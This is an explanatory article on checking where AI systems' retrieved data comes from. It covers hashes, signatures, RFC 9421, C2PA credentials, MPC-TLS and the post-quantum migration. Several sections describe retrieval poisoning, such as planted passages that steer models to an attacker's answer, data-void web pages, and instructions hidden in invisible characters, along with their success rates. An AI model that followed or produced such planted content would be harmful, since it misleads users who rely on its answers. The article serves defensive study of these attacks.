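# Verifying where an AI system's external data comes from: signatures, attestation, oracles and their limits

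## What has to be checked, and the tools for checking it

Many AI systems now answer questions and take actions using data they fetch while running, such as web pages, documents from a search index, and readings from an outside service. Verifying this data means establishing where it came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. The record of its origin and any alterations is called its provenance. RAND's *Data Provenance* gives a definition taken from IBM, in which the record covers each process and transformation the data goes through.

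A retrieval pipeline is the series of steps by which a system fetches outside data, stores or ranks it, and places it before the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common arrangement, a language model answers using documents fetched for the question as well as its training. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version in two steps. A retriever turns the question Q and every stored document T into lists of numbers, f(Q) and f(T), scores each document by the similarity of the two lists, and keeps the k documents with the highest scores. The model then writes an answer from the question and those k documents. The score depends on the document's text, not on who wrote it or whether anyone has edited it since, so without a separate check a forged passage is ranked on the same basis as a genuine one.

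### One request, hop by hop

A tax assistant might have a store of official documents, with one passage that gives the US standard deduction, the amount a taxpayer may subtract from income without itemising expenses, as $15,000 for a single filer. The passage is genuine, since the IRS (2024), the federal tax authority, announced that figure on October 22, 2024, for tax year 2025. An insurance policy might pay out when the temperature at a named airport reaches 40 °C, using a program that reads the temperature from a weather service and releases the money without anyone looking at the number first.

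Both begin with a source that someone could tamper with. At the IRS, staff with publishing rights could change the figure, and so could an intruder who has stolen their credentials. At the airport, someone could change the reading by warming the thermometer, before any software receives it. Somebody has already tampered with a sensor in Paris.

The data then sits on a web host. The host's administrators can alter it, and so can anyone who breaks in or any company that keeps copies of the pages on servers closer to readers. The assistant may never visit irs.gov and may instead get the figure from a news site, an accountant's blog or an online calculator, whose owner can mistype or change it.

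A relay or tool server, a program that fetches pages or calls services on the model's behalf, often sits between the host and the AI system. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) lists what can sit on the path to and from a hosted model: gateways, proxies, middleware that adds default settings or policy text, logging components, and untrusted third-party intermediaries. An audit by Zhang and colleagues, which Guan cites, identified 17 unofficial services that claimed compatibility with official model interfaces, and 45.83% of the endpoints evaluated failed a check of the model's identity. That audit covered relays that carry a model's answers, but a relay that can replace an answer can also replace a document. Relays also alter data without malicious intent. For example, one that rounds to whole degrees will turn 39.6 °C into 40 and trigger the insurance payout.

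The tax passage next enters a document store, where software cuts pages into chunks, short passages that it can index and retrieve one at a time. Anyone with write access can now alter the passage or add a competing one. More people have this access than it may seem, because stores draw on Wikipedia, indexed web pages, company wikis, shared documentation and imports from third parties, according to *DenialRAG* (2026). *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) classes poisoning, the planting or altering of data so that an AI system that uses it goes wrong, among the attacks that happen before retrieval and persist across queries. Cutting pages into chunks can also remove context. The IRS page now opens with a notice that it is historical and may not reflect current law, but a chunk from the middle of the page does not include that notice. The airport reading would normally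 skip the store, but the program could still get yesterday's temperature from a cache, a temporary copy kept to save repeated requests.

The model receives the passage in one block of text with the user's question, the operator's instructions and whatever else the retriever returned. Any of these can cause the answer to depart from the passage, and the model can misquote a correct figure even without their influence.

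An auditor, the last person to check the data, may ask months later what the assistant had read before it answered, or why the insurer paid. By then the web page may have changed and the live reading will be gone, so the evidence is a log, and whoever keeps the log can edit it. A receipt, which is a signed record of what the system retrieved and passed to the model for one answer, partly solves this problem, but only if the system creates it when it answers.

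### How little planted text it takes

PoisonedRAG, which Wei Zou and colleagues published in 2025, is the earlier reference point for attacks on the document store. Each planted passage combines text that gets it retrieved, which can simply be a copy of the question the attacker expects, with text that leads the model to the attacker's chosen answer. *TRIS* (2026) reports that five such passages per question gave a success rate above 90%, and that the attacker needed only access to the document store.

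Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, re-ran the attack and tracked its effects more closely. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering benchmark, and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answer each from the five best-matching passages. With one planted passage per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 64 of the 100 replies; with five, it appeared in 92. Of the 90 replies that gave the attacker's answer only after five passages were planted, 87 reverted when those passages were removed. When the researchers tried the planted passages one at a time, at least one was enough in 91 of the 92 cases. On a second benchmark, HotpotQA, the counts were 60 and 96, though 17 replies contained the attacker's string even without an attack. A model with 70 billion parameters did hardly better on the same questions, at 57 and 95.

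Those counts come from string matching, which also counts replies that name the attacker's answer in order to reject it. When Dahal and Xiong had a second model judge whether each reply endorsed the planted answer, the one-passage figure on Natural Questions fell from 64 to 42, which is still high for a single passage. Adding an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised it to 55. On HotpotQA, filters that look for odd patterns in the retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage but none of the 96 that used five, presumably because five planted passages leave no honest ones to compare them with.

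It is less clear how far these numbers carry over to a large store. Lu and colleagues planted a single document per question and succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases, but for Natural Questions they indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages out of a collection of about 2.7 million. A reproduction of content poisoning by J. Lin (2026), cited in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), found that success fell as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. The percentages are therefore probably higher than an attacker would achieve against a large store. The form of Lu and colleagues' document matters more than its success rate. It acknowledges the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it, and cites authorities for the new one. A forged passage saying that Congress has raised the deduction from $15,000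 to $15,500 would have the same form, and so would an honest report of the increase Congress actually made in 2025. The text alone gives a reader little basis for telling the two apart, so the useful difference is who issued it.

The attack does not need a private document store either. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published one web page on each of 56 topics with little reliable coverage online, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Planted content appeared in 31% of the answers, and in 42.3% when the host site had an established domain or the researchers had submitted it for indexing by hand. Only 26.8% of the planted content that the systems cited or used came with a warning. Appearing in an answer is a weaker result than persuading anyone. The standard deduction is also not an obscure topic like those in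 the study, though a newly created tax relief with an unfamiliar name might well be.

### Five questions inside the word "verified"

People who call a piece of data verified may mean any of five things: that they know who issued it, that it is unchanged, that it is current, that everyone sees the same version, or that it is true. Cryptography can show who issued the data and whether it has been changed, provided the right people hold the keys. Under some conditions it can also help show that the data is current and that everyone sees the same version, but it cannot show that the data is true.

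Who issued a document and whether it has been altered are separate questions. A tax blog's copy of the $15,000 passage may be exact but carry no proof that it came from the IRS, and a document that did come from the IRS may have lost a digit in someone's data store. The issuer's signature covers both questions, but an insider who holds the signing key can sign $15,500 just as easily. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) discusses this insider threat.

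The tax passage is authentic and unaltered, but it is out of date. A 2025 law raised that year's deduction to $15,750, so the passage is wrong even for the "tax year 2025" on its label. The deduction is $16,100 for 2026 (IRS, 2025), and *IRS raises 2027 standard deduction and child tax credit* (Sweet, 2026) reports $16,600 for 2027. Genuine but outdated text misleads models about as much as forged text does. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 points in medicine, law, software and platform policy on which official guidance had reversed. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly with no documents, but adding one superseded document overturned 74 of those answers.

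The same team then held the old document fixed for 50 reversals and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. Dates alone had little effect on the models' answers. When the prompt also gave the date on which the old guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50 depending on the format. This suggests that an end date is more useful than an issue date, and an issuer can include one in the data it signs. An end date would not have helped with the $15,000 passage, though, because nobody at the IRS in October 2024 could have known when a law not yet passed would replace the figure. To catch that kind of change, the system has to check the source again.

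Checking that every reader gets the same data matters when the issuer, or an intermediary, has a reason to treat readers differently. A web host can serve one page to an AI crawler and another to a person with a browser. A weather service could send 40.1 °C to the policyholder and 39.6 °C to the insurer, with a valid signature on each. Giving people different signed answers about the same thing is called equivocation. Signatures do not prevent it, but two recipients who compare their answers can prove it, because the provider cannot disown either one. Without that comparison, it goes undetected.

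An authority sets the deduction, so once a reader has the right document, in force and intact, there is very little room for error. The temperature is a fact about the air, which the weather service only measures, so a reading from a warmed thermometer is false even if its signature is valid. Guan is just as strict about what attestations prove. An attestation is a signed statement by some party or device about what it saw or ran. An attestation on a model's output does not prove the output true, and if the issuer is malicious, it proves only that this issuer signed.

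### The tools

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, from one word to a whole library, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, changing $15,000 to $15,500 gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. A hash protects data only if the hash comes from somewhere the attacker cannot reach, because anyone who can edit both a passage and the hash stored beside it can compute a new hash.

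A digital signature removes that weakness with a secret key. The issuer generates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. To sign a message m, the issuer applies the secret key to m, typically to its hash, and obtains a value s. Anyone can then check s against m and the public key. The check passes only if the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message, so it confirms both who issued the message and that it has not been altered, no matter how many untrusted parties have handled it.

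Signatures depend on certain mathematical problems staying hard to solve. In a joint statement of December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, described no immediate threat to the public, and said that the findings do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that three days earlier the National Security Agency had urged the owners of national security systems to inventory the public-key algorithms and digital signatures they depend on. The advice also suits anyone who builds provenance checks, since signatures made today may have to be verified in an audit years from now.

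A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, such as irs.gov. It is issued by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and operating systems trust in advance. For an ordinary website, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain name but not that the applicant is honest, so a misspelt look-alike domain can hold a valid certificate.

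In TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, the server presents its certificate and signs the opening exchange of messages. The two sides then derive shared session keys that encrypt and authenticate everything that follows. A program that fetches a page from irs.gov over HTTPS can therefore confirm that the page came from irs.gov and that nobody on the network altered it. Saving the page does not prove this to anyone else, because both ends hold the same session keys and either could have produced the record. A TLS transcript proof solves this by having a witness present during the session. A witness that signs an attestation for people who were not there acts as a notary.

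A Merkle tree extends a hash to a large collection. The builder hashes each item, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one value, the root, remains. For four chunks with hashes h1 to h4, the root is H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4)). To prove that the third chunk belongs to the collection, one supplies h4 and H(h1, h2), and the checker recomputes the root from the chunk and those two values. The proof grows very slowly with the size of the collection, so a store of 100,000 chunks needs 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. Publishing the root also helps with sameness, because two people who hold the same root know they are looking at the same collection.

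A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor hashes the program loaded there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A relay running in a TEE can therefore attest that it ran the published fetching program and no other. The checker has to trust the manufacturer and the strength of the seal, and the program will process a false input the same way as a true one.

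An oracle is a service that brings outside data into a system that cannot fetch or check the data itself. That system is usually a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Each computer must reach the same result from the same inputs, so the program cannot open a weather page, which might show each of them something different. An insurance contract written as such a program needs an oracle to supply the airport temperature. An oracle network combines reports from many operators, which guards against a dishonest operator but not against a faulty thermometer that they all read.

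### Which check covers which hop

| Hop | Who could alter the data there | Kind of check that covers it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Staff, intruders with stolen credentials, anyone who can reach the sensor | Comparison with independent sources, directly or through an oracle network | An error that all the sources share |
| Web host | Administrators, intruders, companies that serve copies | The source's own signature on the data; without one, TLS and a certificate, or a TLS transcript proof for outsiders | Under TLS alone, any change made on the host itself |
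| Relay or tool server | Its operator, middleware that rewrites content | The source's signature, checked after the relay; a TEE attestation of the relay's program | Rounding or conversion by an approved program |
| Document store | Everyone with write access, including outside contributors | A signature or hash that travels with each chunk; a Merkle root over the whole store | A genuine passage that is out of date |
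| Model | The operator, other text in the prompt, the model's own errors | A receipt for what reached the model; comparison of the answer with the retrieved passage | A faithful answer from a wrong passage |
| Later audit | Whoever keeps the logs | Signed receipts, with a Merkle root lodged outside the operator's control | Retrievals that the system never recorded |

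## Checking data that the source has signed

A source's signature can still be checked after the data has passed through other systems. When it fails to protect the reader, the cause is usually a mistake in how it was used rather than a flaw in the mathematics, such as taking the key from the wrong place, leaving a field out of the signed message, or accepting an old message as new.

### The procedure, on one temperature reading

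Suppose the insured airport is Phoenix, whose weather station has the code KPHX, and the weather service signs each reading it publishes. The signed message might look like this, with "Cel" as the standard code for degrees Celsius:

```
{"observed":"2026-07-14T22:51:00Z","quantity":"air_temperature","station":"KPHX","unit":"Cel","value":"40.1"}
```

Before the insurer's program acts on the reading, it should do the following, in this order.

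1. Obtain the service's public key, and a reason to believe the key belongs to the service. The key must not come from the message, because an attacker who writes a message can enclose a key with it. A key printed in the insurance contract is a good choice, since both parties can compare it. A key file on the service's website is more convenient, but an intruder on that host can replace the key along with the data, so the signature then adds little to HTTPS. The program should also record what each key is for. It should never accept a key for Phoenix temperatures on a tax document.

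2. Fix the exact bytes that the service signed. 40.1 and 40.10 are the same number to a reader, but they have unrelated hashes. Canonicalisation is a set of rules for writing the same content in exactly one way. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, for example, sorts the fields by name, removes spaces and fixes how numbers look. The alternative is to keep the signed bytes untouched and read the values out of them only after the check. That is simpler, provided the program acts on the copy it checked and ignores any second copy of the reading elsewhere in the message.

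3. Verify the signature with an algorithm chosen in advance. Some early libraries for signed web tokens let the message name the algorithm. An attacker could then name HMAC, a method that makes and checks a tag with one shared secret, and use the service's public key as the secret. Everyone knows the public key, so anyone could make a tag that passed.

4. Check the time and the nonce, a random number that the program sends with its request and that the service must include in what it signs. The time of the observation and the time of the signature both matter, because a service can put a fresh signature on yesterday's reading. The program also needs to remember which readings it has already acted on, or a copy that arrives twice within the hour could release the payment twice.

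5. Check that nobody has revoked the key, by asking the certificate authority or reading the service's current list of keys. A stolen key is the hard case. Signatures from before the theft are still good, but the thief can write any date into a new message. Only a date from someone else can separate the two, such as a time-stamping service that signs the message's hash along with its own clock reading. If the revocation service does not answer, a program that releases money should wait.

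6. Store the evidence as well as the verdict. That means the signed bytes, the signature, the key and its certificates, the answer about revocation and the time of the check. Anyone with write access can change a database field that reads "verified: true", and an auditor cannot repeat the check from it.

A signature protects only the fields it covers. If the service leaves a field unsigned, an attacker can attach a genuine signature to a false context without having the signing key.

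| Field left outside the signature | What an attacker can do with a genuine signature |
|---|---|
| Station | Pass off a reading from Death Valley as one from the insured airport |
| Time of observation | Replay last summer's hottest reading on any day |
| Unit | Turn 41 °F, a cold morning of 5 °C, into 41 °C |
| Value | Write in any number |
| Kind of reading | Present a forecast, or the temperature of the runway surface, as measured air temperature |
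| Request or nonce | Answer one question with the service's genuine reply to another |

A signature over all of these fields is just as valid when the service itself has the temperature wrong.

### Signing a service's responses

HTTPS protects the reading only within a single TLS connection. *HTTP Message Signatures*, by Backman, Richer and Sporny, gives the example of a service behind a gateway that ends the TLS connection and opens another. This Internet Engineering Task Force standard, RFC 9421, lets a sender sign chosen parts of an HTTP message so that the signature remains valid after the message passes through such a gateway.

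The sender builds a text called the signature base, with one line for each part it wants to cover, and signs that. For the Phoenix reading the base could be:

```
"@status": 200
"content-digest": sha-256=:…:
"@method";req: GET
"@authority";req: api.weather.example
"@path";req: /stations/KPHX/latest
"@signature-params": ("@status" "content-digest" "@method";req "@authority";req "@path";req);created=1784069700;expires=1784070000;nonce="b7k2…";keyid="kphx-2026"
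```

The lines with "req" come from the client's request, so this signature is valid only for a response to a request about KPHX. The signature also covers the last line, which contains the times, the nonce and the key's name. In this example, the signature expires after five minutes. The service sends the signature and the list of covered parts in two headers, but doesn't send the base. The client rebuilds the base from its own copy of the request and the response it received, then checks the signature against it. Relays can reorder headers or change the capitalization of their names without invalidating the signature, because the rules for building the base remove those differences.

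The signature base includes the response body, which holds the temperature, only as a hash in the Content-Digest header. A client that checks the signature but doesn't recompute the hash will accept a body in which a relay has changed 39.6 to 40.1, since the header and the signature still match. If an honest relay compresses the body on the way, the hash changes and a client that recomputes it rejects a genuine reading.

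It is just as easy to choose the wrong parts of a message to sign. In one example, Backman and colleagues leave the query, the part of a web address after the question mark, out of the signature because it does not matter to the application they describe. If a weather service that takes the station from the query (?station=KPHX) copied that example, its signature would not link the reading to the airport. An attacker can also add a second signature to a message, valid under the attacker's own key, so the client has to accept only signers it expects.

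The standard also calls an HMAC tag a "signature". With HMAC, the weather service and the insurer share the secret key, so the insurer could have produced the tag itself. The tag therefore lets the insurer check that the data came from the weather service, but it doesn't prove this to the policyholder.

In RFC 9421, Backman and colleagues leave many decisions to whoever applies the standard, including which parts of a message a sender must sign, where the keys come from and which algorithms are acceptable. A customer therefore learns little from a provider's claim to support RFC 9421 until the provider publishes those choices. Backman and colleagues also recommend testing with invalid signatures. A program that has stopped checking signatures still accepts valid ones, so if someone turns off the check while debugging, the change can go unnoticed.

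The design works better for live data than for archived data. To repeat the check months later, an auditor needs both the response and the parts of the original request that the signature covers, and most logs keep neither in full.

### Credentials that travel with a file

People also share documents and pictures outside HTTP, so the signatures have to travel with the files. The main open standard for this is Content Credentials, from the industry group Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the software or camera that makes a file writes statements about it, called assertions, such as when and with what tool it was made. It wraps the assertions into a claim, signs the claim, and binds assertions, claim and signature into one unit, the manifest. An editing program can add its own manifest, and the manifests together form the file's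 history.

One assertion holds a hash of the file's content, which ties the manifest to that file. If someone moves the manifest to a different picture, the hash will not match. A checker must therefore confirm that the signature on the claim is valid and that the hashes still match both the assertions and the file.

X.509 certificates, the same kind that websites use, give a checker reason to trust the key. C2PA (2025) lists a preference for established standards as a design goal. C2PA also keeps a trust list of the authorities whose certificates a checker should accept. If a certificate is outside that list, a valid signature shows only that somebody holds a key.

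If a file format has no room for a manifest, C2PA allows the manifest to be stored in a separate repository, where the checker can look it up. If a camera was offline when it signed, C2PA also lets software that handles the file later add a trusted time-stamp, which proves that the file and its manifest existed by that date.

### What happens to signed plain text

Plain text has no separate place for a manifest, since every character is content. Version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification (2026) includes a method for hiding the manifest among the characters. Unicode, the standard list of characters for all writing systems, has 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that normally adjust the look of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a program can use one selector for each value and write the manifest as a run of invisible characters in the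 text. The characters are valid, though this use departs from Unicode's rules for them.

Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification has three methods for attaching a manifest to text. HTML pages carry the manifest in a script or link element, and structured text such as source code carries it in a comment or a header block. Only unstructured text needs the invisible characters, which the specification advises using only where no other method is feasible. The documentation of the *c2pa_unstructured_text* library repeats this advice. Another library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, implements all three methods.

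If a tax publisher signed the $15,000 passage as plain text, readers could still verify it after copying the whole document from one program to another, as the designers intended. This requires both programs to keep the invisible characters. Readers could not verify a single copied paragraph, because the copy would either lack the manifest or include one whose hash no longer matches the shorter text.

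Cleaning text usually destroys its credential. Many pipelines strip invisible characters on purpose, because attackers hide instructions for language models in them, and this leaves ordinary unsigned text. The result does not look suspicious, because most text never had a signature. A milder cleaner that only collapses double spaces or straightens curly quotation marks leaves the manifest in place but makes the hash check fail, so a harmless edit looks like tampering. Credentials in HTML are also lost, because programs that extract readable text from a web page discard the script and link elements that hold them.

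Splitting the document into chunks breaks verification in any case. The hash covers the whole document and the manifest sits in one place, so the chunk containing the deduction will probably have no manifest, and the chunk with the manifest will fail the check. The pipeline therefore has to verify the original file before cleaning or splitting it, and attach the result to each chunk by some other means.

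### Who signs today

In the tax example, a signed source covers only one of the two figures, which is still better than in most cases. The US Government Publishing Office digitally signs the PDF files of federal laws, so a program can check the 2025 statute that set the standard deduction at $15,750. The 2026 figure of $16,100 is an inflation adjustment that the IRS announced on a web page protected only by HTTPS. The European Union has gone further. Since July 2013, the authentic edition of its Official Journal has been the electronic one, which carries an electronic signature.

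Airport weather reports use a short text code called METAR, which has no field for a signature. Some commercial data is signed. In 2020, for example, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase began publishing prices signed with its own key so that programs on a blockchain could check them.

The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for the news industry, keeps a list of publishers whose certificates it has verified. The BBC, Canada's CBC and Germany's WDR were among the first on it, and they mostly sign pictures and video. Signing is furthest along for photographs. Google's Pixel 10 phones automatically attach Content Credentials to the pictures they take.

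RFC 9421 is most visibly used to sign requests to websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests so that websites can tell it from impostors, but the websites seldom sign the data they send back.

Some sources don't sign their data even when they are required to. The US government told its agencies to adopt DNSSEC, a system for signing the records that translate domain names into network addresses, by December 2009. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, notes that nearly seventeen years later the government's own monitoring still finds federal domains without it. Signing has spread faster in software, because the package registries built it into their upload tools. About 17% of uploads to the Python Package Index in 2025 came with a signed attestation of how the project had built the package.

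A retrieval pipeline that accepted only signed sources would currently exclude nearly everything, including the IRS. A missing signature is informative only when the publisher is known to sign its data.

### Valid signatures on the wrong things

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera with a firmware update in August 2025. The camera held a certificate from Nikon and signed the pictures it took. Within weeks, a photographer who posts as Horshack got around this protection using the multiple-exposure mode, which laid a new exposure over a picture already on the memory card without checking where that picture had come from. Horshack converted an AI-generated image into Nikon's raw format and used it as the first layer, and the camera signed the result as its own photograph.

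Nikon suspended the service in September and then revoked the certificates it had issued. The signing program had accepted input it could not verify; nobody had stolen a key or broken an algorithm. Forged and genuine pictures carried the same kind of signature, so photographers who had used the feature properly also lost their credentials. The revocation protects only people whose software checks for it, and only if it is backdated to the day the fault appeared, because forgeries made before Nikon acted would otherwise have dates that look valid.

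Software registries have had the same trouble with provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which code repository and automated workflow built a package. In December 2024 attackers got into the build workflow of Ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition, and two malicious releases came out with valid attestations. The attackers later used a stolen access token to upload two more releases, which had no attestations. Requiring attestations would have blocked only the second pair.

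A similar attack hit TanStack, a family of widely used JavaScript libraries, on a larger scale in May 2026. Attackers ran their own code inside the project's release workflow and published malicious versions of dozens of packages, again with valid attestations. The attestations were accurate, because the named workflow had built the packages.

In the equivalent attack on the weather service, an intruder would feed false numbers to the signing program without ever touching the key. Keeping the key in secure hardware would not prevent this, so a provider has to guard the systems that supply data to that program as closely as the key.

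### Replacing the algorithms

Most signatures in use today rely on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems behind both. NIST, the American standards body, has chosen replacements that should resist quantum computers. The main one for signatures is ML-DSA, which comes in three strengths. At every strength, its public keys and signatures are much larger than those of Ed25519, a popular elliptic-curve scheme.

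| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signature as text in an HTTP header (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 88 |
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 | 512 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3,228 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 4,412 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 6,172 |

The Phoenix reading is about 110 bytes long, so even the smallest ML-DSA signature is 22 times the size of the data. Large signatures can also exceed software limits. When the web server nginx relays responses, it sets aside 4 or 8 kilobytes by default for all of a response's headers, depending on the machine, and an ML-DSA-65 signature alone overflows the smaller allowance. The same signature takes up about 13,000 bytes when encoded in C2PA's invisible characters, most of which take four bytes each. Signing each of 100,000 chunks would produce 331 megabytes of signatures with ML-DSA-65, compared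 with 6.4 megabytes with Ed25519, which is a strong reason to sign one Merkle root for the whole collection instead.

Until this month, the usual advice was to plan for the move to post-quantum cryptography over several years. The weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported in their joint statement of December 5 have shortened that timeline. Researchers at the two companies found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies told the US government promptly and are moving their own systems by the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

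The companies' statement does not name an algorithm or disclose whether an attacker could forge signatures, read encrypted traffic or do both, or how much computing an attack would need. It gives no evidence that anyone can forge an Ed25519 or RSA signature today. It also does not show that either scheme is safe, because it exempts only the post-quantum standards and its reassurance to the public is a judgement about the present.

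The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) noted in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the list of algorithms in the National Security Agency's December 2 advisory included elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, along with the family that includes Ed25519, but not RSA. Valsorda inferred from this that 256-bit curves, including Ed25519 and the very common P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

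Hurst read the same list with less confidence, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list would look the same with or without a new attack. That is a good objection, and the public wording does not settle the matter. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, who had a private briefing. Prince advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected, which is broader than Valsorda's conclusion. According to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256 on December 3. The NSA, in a statement with two other US agencies, saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda thinks this wording allows for an attack that only a few rich organisations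 could afford.

The post-quantum schemes are newer, and researchers are still testing them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. In late November the company published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, which works only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. Both results are reasons to build checks in which the algorithm is a setting, so that the next change does not require new software, but neither is a reason to stay with Ed25519.

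A checker that accepts either an Ed25519 or an ML-DSA signature is only as secure as the weaker of the two, because an attacker can choose which one to forge. It has to require both or stop accepting Ed25519. Similarly, Hurst points out that an attacker who can forge certificates under an old root threatens every program that still trusts that root, even if the program also trusts the replacement. Where ML-DSA is not yet available, Valsorda suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384 as a stopgap.

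RFC 9421 is behind on this. Its registry opened with six algorithms, none of them post-quantum, and two (Ed25519 and ECDSA with P-256) use the curves Valsorda distrusts. But the standard allows other algorithms, so a weather service and an insurer can agree to use ML-DSA and set it in their configuration.

If Ed25519 is broken in 2028, an auditor checking a reading supposedly signed in 2026 cannot tell whether the service signed it then or a forger signed it after the break. A trusted time-stamp proves that the signature existed before anyone could forge it, provided the stamp uses a stronger algorithm and is added before forgery becomes practical. C2PA's time-stamp manifests do this for files, and an insurer could do the same for its log of readings by time-stamping one hash of the whole log.

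## Proving the origin of web data that nobody signed

The IRS page on the 2026 deduction and airport weather reports are unsigned, but an AI system that fetches them over HTTPS can still verify where they came from. This check is enough if the organisation that uses the answer also made the request and doesn't need to prove the data's origin to anyone else.

Further proof matters when someone else made the request, such as a tool server that fetched the page, or an AI agent running on a machine whose owner would profit from a different answer. It also matters when the person who needs convincing was not connected when the data was fetched, such as an auditor, or an insurer who receives a claim a week after the heatwave.

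### Why a saved session convinces nobody else

A TLS server signs only the handshake, the opening exchange of messages. Every later record carries a tag computed with a session key that the client also holds. The tag therefore proves a record's origin only to the client, which can rule out having made the record itself. A client that received 39.6 °C can write a record containing 40.1 °C, compute a valid tag for it and save the result as the weather service's reply. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless*, published in June 2026 by TLSNotary, an open-source project that develops one of the methods below, compares such a saved reply to a screenshot.

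A zero-knowledge proof added after the session does not establish where the data came from. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) considers having the client record its encrypted session and then prove in zero knowledge that the records decrypt properly, that the tags are valid and that the reply says what the client claims. It rejects the idea because records forged by the client would pass the same checks. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes something very close to this for AI agents, in which the agent records its own session and proves that the handshake was valid and that certain fields were in the response. A real handshake followed by invented data would pass, and the steps the paper lists do not involve a witness.

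So a witness has to be present during the session. It can withhold part of the key until the client has committed to the data it received, it can relay the traffic and keep a copy, or it can be a program in a secure enclave that makes the request.

### MPC-TLS: splitting the keys

Multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs without revealing them to each other. In MPC-TLS, a client and a witness use it to act together as a single TLS client. The server runs ordinary TLS without changes.

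Zhang and colleagues explain their protocol with an older type of TLS encryption that uses separate keys for secrecy and for tags, which makes it easier to follow. Here G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, and multiplying it by a secret number gives a public key. The steps for the Phoenix temperature are as follows.

1. The client opens the connection. The weather service returns its certificate and a signed one-time public key, Y_S = s_S·G. The client forwards both to the witness, and each of them checks the signature.
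2. The witness picks a secret s_V and sends s_V·G to the client. The client picks its own secret s_P and sends the service the sum, Y_P = s_P·G + s_V·G.
3. The service computes the shared secret Z = s_S·Y_P, as it would with any visitor. The client can compute only s_P·Y_S and the witness only s_V·Y_S. Those two values add up to Z.
4. From their two shares, client and witness jointly derive the session keys. The client gets the encryption key and one share of the tag key, and the witness gets the other share.
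5. Together they compute the tag on the request, without the witness learning what the request contains. The client sends it.
6. The encrypted reply arrives. The client hands it to the witness exactly as received. It cannot yet make a valid tag, so it cannot have swapped in a reply of its own.
7. The witness now reveals its share of the tag key. The client checks that the reply is genuine, then shows the witness the temperature or proves a statement about it, such as "at least 40 °C".

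By step 7 the client could forge records, but the witness already has the real ones. Newer TLS encryption uses one key to both encrypt and authenticate records, so the client and the witness split that key instead.

The client can reveal part of the reply and hide the rest, which is useful for a bank statement but risky for a weather page. A page about Phoenix might contain "40.1" as tomorrow's forecast, as the reading from another station, or because the site repeats the visitor's search terms. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who sends customer service a message containing "balance": $5000, opens the page that displays the message, and reveals only those characters. They would have the client prove where the revealed text sits in the structure of the reply. For the insurance claim, the witness should require the station, time, unit and kind of reading along with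 the value, the same fields a signature would have to cover.

Because the client connects from its own address, the weather service cannot tell the session from an ordinary visit. An attacker on the network can block the connection but cannot pose as the service without the private key for its certificate. The client and the witness must not collude, because together they hold the whole session key and can forge any response.

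TLSNotary's software uses this design by default but is still immature. The team's roadmap, PSE's *TLSNotary*, lists support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, as paused, so the software can't yet work with servers that accept only TLS 1.3.

### Proxy mode: the witness carries the traffic

MPC-TLS requires a lot of traffic between client and witness. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* describes a lighter alternative in which the witness opens the connection to the server, forwards encrypted packets in both directions and keeps a copy. The client performs a normal handshake through the witness and holds the full session keys. The witness cannot read the traffic, but it has a record that the client cannot change.

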